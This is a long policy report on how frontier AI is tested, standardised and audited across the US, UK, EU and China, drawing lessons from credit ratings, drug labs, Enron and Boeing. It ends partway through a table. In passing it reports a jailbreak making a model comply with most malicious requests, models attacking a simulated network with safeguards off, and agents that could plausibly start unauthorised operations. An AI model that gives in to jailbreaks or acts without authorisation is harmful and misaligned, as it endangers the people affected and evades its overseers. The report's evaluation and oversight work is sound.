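The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, has maintained the country's measurement standards since 1901. Its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which NIST has since updated and renamed to match the administration's term for AI, lists research, testing, guidelines and standards, but not enforcement, as the agency's work in the field.

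NIST's best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. It advises organisations on how to assign responsibility for AI risks, identify them, measure them and deal with them. The framework is voluntary, and NIST states that it does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a law does, but there is no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

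The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models before and after release. CAISI needs a company's consent to examine its models, except for open models, which anyone can download. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The result may have put off some customers, but the model stayed available for download.

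The British government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI publishes test results, research and free software for running evaluations. It depends on agreements with developers for early access to their models, so a company unhappy with the institute's findings could stop cooperating.

Even when testing is voluntary, a bad result can lead to a quick repair. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. But OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix those flaws, and the repair was cheap. Companies have less incentive to act on voluntary test results when the right response would cost them months of sales.

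### A British test and OpenAI's category

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both of OpenAI's newest models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The institute had built the network, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

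Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra at 12. If the runs were independent, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions, because

0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05

An institute with a small budget can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but proving that the model almost never causes harm is much harder and could take millions of tests.

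AISI warns that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. It switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

AISI considered the result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI's test seems closer to the second condition. OpenAI wrote both conditions and had applied them to Astra three months before AISI published its report.

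The measurement was still valuable because outsiders no longer had to take OpenAI's word for what its models could do. But Britain has no legal category of its own for such a model, so being one has no legal consequences there. According to Constantin, the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice put the immediate work on the possible victims of an attack.

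### American reviews before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to frontier models before wider release. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes the order as well short of a mandatory system and a retreat from an earlier draft with a much longer review period. By July, officials were negotiating with the companies over benchmarks, timelines and who should get access to new models in the United States and abroad.

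The government had also used a stronger power, export controls, which led Anthropic to temporarily shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), says the technology returned in July "with the government in the loop". The government can therefore interrupt the sale of a frontier model, but export controls exist to keep technology from particular foreigners, and the government had published no safety test that Anthropic could have prepared for. After the shutdown, any developer might hesitate to refuse a request for voluntary access.

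The administration finished a framework for reviewing models before release by its own deadline of 1 August, but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House showed it to selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from the left and the right in writing to ask for its publication. The organisations argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

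The complaint is persuasive because a company that has read the framework can plan its tests and release dates around it, while a competitor has to guess. Some test questions should stay secret, partly because a developer could train a model on them, but that doesn't justify hiding deadlines, procedures or the kinds of ability that cause concern. The FDA publishes detailed guidance on drug trials while protecting each company's data.

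In September, opponents blocked a bill that would have required review before release. Review in the United States therefore still depends on companies' consent, although the government also has export controls.

### From a European law to a technical standard

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or controls safety equipment. It leaves most ordinary software alone. General-purpose models have a separate chapter.

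The duties for high-risk systems are broad. For example, a provider must reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", but the act gives no number. The EU has regulated many products in this way since 1985. Legislators state essential requirements, and private standards bodies write harmonised standards that explain how to meet them. For AI, the two bodies are the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. The process has five steps:

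1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends the standards bodies a request. It did so for AI on 22 May 2023.
2. A committee drafts the standards. CEN and CENELEC had set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. National standards bodies appoint the experts. Commission officials attend but cannot vote.
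3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its original request.
5. If satisfied, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the matching requirements. The European Parliament or a member state can still object.

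A voluntary standard can become the normal way to comply with the law. A company may ignore the standard and show in some other way that it complies, but few will want to, because they would have to invent a method and defend it to the authorities.

The committee's choices can settle questions that legislators left open. Suppose an employer uses software to shortlist 80 people from 100 men and 100 women, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Software that made no mistakes would choose those 50 men and 30 women, so the selection rate would be 50% for men and 30% for women. Software that chose 40 of each would make the rates equal, but it would have to reject 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women. The first program would fail a test for equal selection rates, and the second would fail a test for equal error rates. Someone has to decide which program is unfair,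 because statistics can only describe the conflict.

*Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, describes the resulting dilemma. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to make such choices itself. But if it waits for people with opposing interests to agree, they may never do so, because researchers have not settled how to detect and reduce bias. The Commission acknowledged the difficulty of turning fundamental rights into technical standards when it redrafted its request in January 2025.

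The European Commission's check on standards is only a partial safeguard. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it must make sure that a standard matches the law but has no power to interfere in technical content beyond that. Many different standards could match the law where it requires only that something be "acceptable".

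### Late standards, later duties

The first request set a deadline of April 2025, although the act was not final until more than a year after the request. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. The committee missed the April deadline. In June the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed.

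In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures. The two bodies would let a standard that passed the enquiry skip the separate formal vote, and would have small groups finish the most delayed drafts. This saved time but reduced the consensus that gives such standards their authority.

The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, on quality management, came out in October 2026, about three years and five months after the request for standards. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month, lists the rest as still under development.

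Under the original timetable, companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties before most of the standards existed. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In mid-2026 the Parliament and the member states' Council adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one official reason for the delay. Another was that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

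Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only gave itself more time. Someone who thinks the duties are right would instead object that people turned down by faulty recruitment software will wait 16 months longer for protection.

If the standards fail, the act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of compliance. In its February reply, the Commission said it had no plans to do this yet but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It valued the agreement that committees can produce, and replacing their work would have required staff. Still, a committee has less reason to hurry if missing a deadline postpones the law instead of passing the job to someone else, and some members' employers gain from the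 delay. That doesn't show that anyone stalled, since a new subject and an unfinished law would have slowed any committee.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a January report by a group that campaigns against corporate influence, argues that companies are writing the rules for their own AI products in private. The report identified 143 participants in JTC 21 and classified them by the interest they appeared to represent. It found that 55% came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025). In its questions to the Commission, the group put the share of academics at 16% and civil society at 9% (reproduced in European Commission, 2025).

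The committee's own survey two months later found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to the European Commission. The labels may explain much of the gap between the two studies. A self-employed consultant could count as corporate in the first and independent in the second, and the consultant's clients might matter more than either label.

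Outsiders can't easily settle this because the official list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct also tells participants not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they pass on information from outside the official minutes.

A headcount is an imperfect measure of influence. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, which limits what one company's staff can do. But a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and write the first draft, while a charity may have one person covering several committees. The EU gives four organisations, representing consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses, a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work in all fields. They report that the length and cost of the process still hold them back. One of the four, Small Business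 Standards, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, so the largest companies do not hold every important position.

The Commission defends industry's central role, saying that the work needs people who know the technology and that companies are the main users of the standards. CEN and CENELEC reply that they have done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group, the public enquiry and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers. These efforts help people follow the work, but they do not show who proposed a particular clause.

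### When a private standard becomes law

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice made this secrecy harder to defend. In the first, a builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed cracks in a Dublin building on defective stone from a supplier, and the case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. In October 2016 the court held that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it, so the court can interpret it. The court based this partly on the Commission's close supervision of how the standards bodies work.

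The second case was about access to standards, which standards bodies sell to earn money. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The court ruled in their favour in March 2024 because people have an overriding interest in reading the law that applies to them.

Corporate Europe Observatory argued in a complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that if the standards are law, the European Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and consultants should name their clients. The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it appears in the *Official Journal*, so the rulings do not cover drafts or minutes. It also rejected applying its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, because they would exclude AI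 companies.

The last point is a reasonable objection to excluding companies but a weak objection to disclosure, because a committee can keep an engineer from a large AI company and still tell the public where the engineer works.

In her May 2026 letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, welcomed the Commission's cooperation but still had concerns about access to agendas, minutes and the committee's membership. Her final decision is dated 25 November, and the Ombudsman announced it two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

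Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more open procedures and made several suggestions, which are not binding. The decision clears the Commission of breaching its duties but does not show that the committee is balanced.

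### A certificate without a limit on harm

Europe might have saved time by adopting an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work by setting a policy, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, checking the results and correcting mistakes. An organisation can be certified for doing this, but the standard sets no limit on the harm the organisation's products may cause.

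The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement on quality management. The standard defines risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice directs attention to whatever might interfere with the organisation's objectives, whereas the act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the standard's definition, a lender could run an orderly process, record that its software wrongly rejects many applicants, decide that this is tolerable for its business and still have a well-managed system.

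The standard still has some use, because a company that keeps no records and gives nobody responsibility for safety will probably handle any limit badly. But a certificate of good management does not show whether a model is safe enough.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

None of the European standards in progress specifically covers frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It relies instead on a code of practice that independent experts wrote much faster.

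The Commission appointed 13 experts, most of them academics, to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. The work began with a meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts published three drafts before releasing the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline.

Companies also had considerable influence here. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group claimed large technology companies pressed the Commission to weaken the code. The groups objected that model developers got special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer ways to be heard. The US government's mission to the EU also sent a letter opposing the code.

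Signing the code is voluntary. By August 2025 about 25 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs the code must write a framework, test its models, report serious incidents and send its assessments to the Commission's AI Office. It must consider at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A public process can require companies to assess risks they have stopped tracking. OpenAI stopped tracking political persuasion under its own framework in April 2025, and three months later the code again required it to assess large-scale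 manipulation in Europe.

The code lets each developer decide how much risk to tolerate, but the developer has to define its criteria and justify them. California's SB 53 is similar in this respect, but the AI Office has more power than California's officials. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to companies that did not sign the code, because their duties come from the act.

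The European Parliament timeline notes that only a harmonised standard creates a presumption that a company has complied, so a developer that follows the code has good evidence of compliance but less certainty. Thirteen experts can finish sooner than a committee that needs the agreement of national bodies across Europe, but fewer people will have accepted the result. For a technology that changes every few months, the faster method seems better for choosing tests. It is less obviously better for deciding how much risk Europeans should bear, which the code's drafters mostly avoided doing.

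### China's state-led standards

In China the state directs the whole process. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, requires companies to assess and register many chatbots before offering them to the public. A national standards committee under government direction writes the tests, with companies and research institutes taking part. Under its 2024 requirements, a company had to put at least 1,000 test questions to its model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Unlike Europe or the United States, China has therefore had a numerical pass mark backed by a regulator. But the pass mark mainly concerns what a chatbot says and does not limit the chance of a catastrophe. The first kind of forbidden content is anything that violates "core socialist values".

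Chinese experts have begun to discuss that danger in similar terms to Western experts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), recommends testing models before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and state research bodies, as well as foreign specialists. The report also assesses 24 countries' readiness for frontier AI. Most had done better at creating institutions than at evaluating models and verifying what companies tell them, and fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

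## Who checks compliance and who pays the checker

A safety standard protects people only if someone finds out when a company breaks it. Public inspectors do some of this work, but private laboratories, accountants and engineers do much of it, and the company they check often chooses and pays them. Several older industries learned through expensive failures that what these private checkers report depends on who pays them, what they are allowed to see, and what happens to them if they are wrong.

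### Ratings that the seller paid for

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, American rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated mortgage securities, so a private agency's rating worked as a safety standard. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s began charging the companies whose bonds they rated.

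Moody's switched to charging issuers before S&P did, so the accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie could compare the two methods of payment in a 2012 study. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P switched in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The change in who paid is the most likely explanation, since both agencies were rating the same bonds.

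In 2006, Moody's earned $887 million, 44% of its revenue, from rating mortgage securities and similar products. An investment bank that disliked the rating it was likely to get could go to another agency. That year Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and 83% of them later lost it, according to the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and they might have made that mistake no matter who paid them.

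The agencies risked little by being wrong. American courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by free speech, and a federal rule shielded the agencies from some lawsuits over ratings quoted in offering documents. Congress repealed that rule in July 2010. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. The law required some bonds to include those quotes, so sales of those bonds stalled. Within days, the SEC waived the requirement. Liability gives checkers a reason to be careful, but too much of it may lead them to refuse the work.

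### Rats that nobody examined

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, once performed more than a third of American toxicology testing. Drug and pesticide makers paid it for the animal studies they needed to get their products approved. In 1976 an FDA scientist, Adrian Gross, became suspicious of one of its rat studies and visited the laboratory. Investigators found that many animals had decomposed before anyone examined them, and that staff had invented results to fill the gaps. Government reviewers rejected 618 of the 867 studies they audited (71%). A jury convicted three former officials of the company in 1983.

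The FDA responded in 1978 with rules on good laboratory practice. A laboratory must follow a written plan, keep its raw data, and have people outside the study team check the work. FDA inspectors can examine the records and disqualify a laboratory. Manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories, but an invented result is now much harder to hide.

Compliance with these rules can show that a study took place as described, but not that its question was useful. AI evaluators could adopt the same practice fairly cheaply by keeping every test question, model answer and score for an inspector to sample.

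### An overseer for auditors

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million to check its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other services, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it upset Enron's managers. Enron had hidden large debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen collapsed the following year after it was convicted of obstructing the investigation, though the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

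Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002. The act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required independent directors, instead of managers, to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body under the SEC. The board inspects audit firms, reads their working papers and can fine or ban them. A fee on listed companies and brokers pays for the board, so no audit firm can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

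Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, which gave the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux a comparison group. Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Inspection seems to make auditors tougher, but it does not make them reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. (They deliberately choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.)

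The board also needed protection from the firms it inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from people who had left the board for KPMG or hoped to. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Boeing's engineers, acting for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's engineers. Boeing paid about 1,500 of its employees to do this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. The FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

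In 2016 Boeing expanded MCAS, flight software that could push a plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Key FAA officials did not know how much more powerful the system had become. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing's engineers had the expertise and access that outside checkers usually lack, but they weren't independent. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept the system in 2020, but it required the FAA to approve each new engineer in the role and created penalties for managers who interfere with the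 engineers' work.

### The Gujarat experiment

These failures had several causes, so they cannot show how much a change in payment would have helped. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) gives better evidence, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required polluting factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half of them kept the usual arrangement. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

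- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did according to independent measurements. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both arrangements in the same year reported more truthfully under the new one, so lack of skill does not explain the false reports.

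The factories also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. The overall improvement was modest, but it came without any change to the pollution limits or the penalties.

Because the researchers made the changes together, they could not fully separate the effects. The repeated measurements probably mattered a good deal. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent one-in-five chance of a second measurement, the chance that at least one gets checked is

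1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.89, or 89%

More inspection does not always help much, though. In a second Gujarat experiment, published in 2018, the same researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and found only a slight improvement in compliance. The extra visits were assigned at random, and inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on them than on visits that officials had chosen themselves.

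### What AI evaluators may see

The best-known outside evaluator of frontier models is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although the companies give it large amounts of free access to their models. METR also developed an early version of the idea behind frontier safety frameworks, so it now judges companies partly by a kind of rule it promoted.

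METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists model evaluations going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Developers cooperated in most of them. The exceptions were mainly Chinese open models, which METR could test without permission.

METR therefore avoids the rating agencies' problem with payment, but it depends on companies for access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their strongest internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but not make them robust. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected how it designed the exercise and some of its judgments. It challenged relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very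 relevant to its conclusions.

METR has worked under several sets of terms in 2026.

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | The strongest internal models, their written reasoning and internal data | Withdraw silently or redact its own information, but not block the report |
| Review of one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, published in October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redact or veto the review |
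| Study of Anthropic's research speed, August–October | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose this |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Almost everything Anthropic's own risk team can use | Not veto METR's risk analysis |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), says that Anthropic made no redactions and that Anthropic's feedback did not change the reviewers' conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the newest arrangement, in which six METR staff have company hardware and office space.

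Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this arrangement to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges is right about authority, because a bank cannot tell its supervisor to leave. METR's independence is harder to judge, since it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public despite these ties.

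In May, for example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but said Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. An outside reviewer can apparently improve a company's report without legal power, at least when the correction is easy to make.

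### How fast is Anthropic's research?

METR's November reviews of Anthropic concerned a more consequential number, the doubling in the pace of progress that the company's policy treats as a threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

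*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

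METR published two documents on 5 November. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's data and about 15 staff interviews. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

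Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the public part of the calculation. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single score, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

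An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both above and below two, so whoever applies the threshold has to use judgment. The result also depends on what is measured. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this can be consistent with a doubling of overall progress, because researchers' labour is only one input and faster researchers still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas.

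In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

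Readers cannot fully check METR's estimate either. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and it is a safety reason if faster progress is dangerous, but withholding the information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledging that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

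METR did not test the unreleased models itself or ask to. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this. One member of METR's team had also received a job offer from Anthropic. The person declined, METR disclosed the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR handled this properly, but the KPMG case is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

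Earlier that week, according to Cotra, Anthropic had said in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, wrote on 6 November that the threshold already seemed to have been crossed. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

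The order of events suggests that METR's report had some influence but does not prove it, because Anthropic had the underlying data all along. Investors can also sue over a materially false statement in a share-offering document, even if it was an honest mistake, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be careful about what it wrote there. METR could publish its disagreement, but only Anthropic could decide that the threshold had been met.

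Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence secret. The public sees a short opinion, but the oversight board can read the working papers behind it. No equivalent body has a routine right to see METR's redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the study and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. A subpoena might work once, but a regulator with standing access could compare several companies year after year.

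### Who counts as an auditor?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such a system. It proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including its security, its decisions and the models it uses internally, and grade each audit by how much confidence it deserves.

The plan has four assurance levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and mainly judges a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and looks at the whole company. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically possible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

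METR's November study seems to fall between the first two levels. METR saw a great deal of confidential data, but it relied on Anthropic's records and examined only one kind of risk.

Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving between an audit firm and an AI company. Standard contracts would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. An audit's conclusions would expire when an important assumption behind them stopped being true, which might have helped when Boeing changed MCAS. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, and for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board. The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain from more auditing, but most of the independence rules would make those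 organisations' work harder.

The White House accord contains almost none of this detail. Its signatories must hire an external auditor by the end of December, but *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), published in Fortune, points out that the accord does not specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main dangers. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from formal qualifications for assessors, but the accord does have this gap. It also lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, as Enron did.

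Companies can set stricter rules for themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It names the consulting company Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture also sells services built on Claude, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough that this business may not make it dependent on Anthropic, but the accord does not give anyone other than Anthropic the job of deciding whether it does.

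To copy the Gujarat reforms, a developer would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign evaluators at random and recheck some of their work. Random assignment would achieve little at first, because so few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Rechecking could start sooner, with a government institute repeating a random fifth of an evaluator's tests without saying in advance which ones.

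That would work for tests that give a definite result, such as how often a jailbreak succeeds. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so an auditor has little to check against. An accountant, by contrast, can compare a company's books with existing accounting rules. METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration is a judgment drawn from mixed evidence, and other experts can test it only if they see that evidence.

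## How long standards took to earn trust

An auditor needs settled rules to check against, and the rules for frontier AI are only a few years old. Regulators of drugs, nuclear power and banks also once lacked settled rules. They took between nine and 129 years to get from a legal power to a test that others relied on, depending on which dates are used as the start and end.

### Four timelines

Most of the dates below are for the United States. Legal authority means a law that let officials act against an unsafe product or firm. A detailed test is a public rule or method specific enough for an outsider to apply. Acceptance means that a court, the regulated firms or a foreign government relied on the test.

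| Industry | First wide use | First legal authority | First detailed test | First acceptance | Authority to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 1870 | 1906 | 1970 | 1973 | 67 years |
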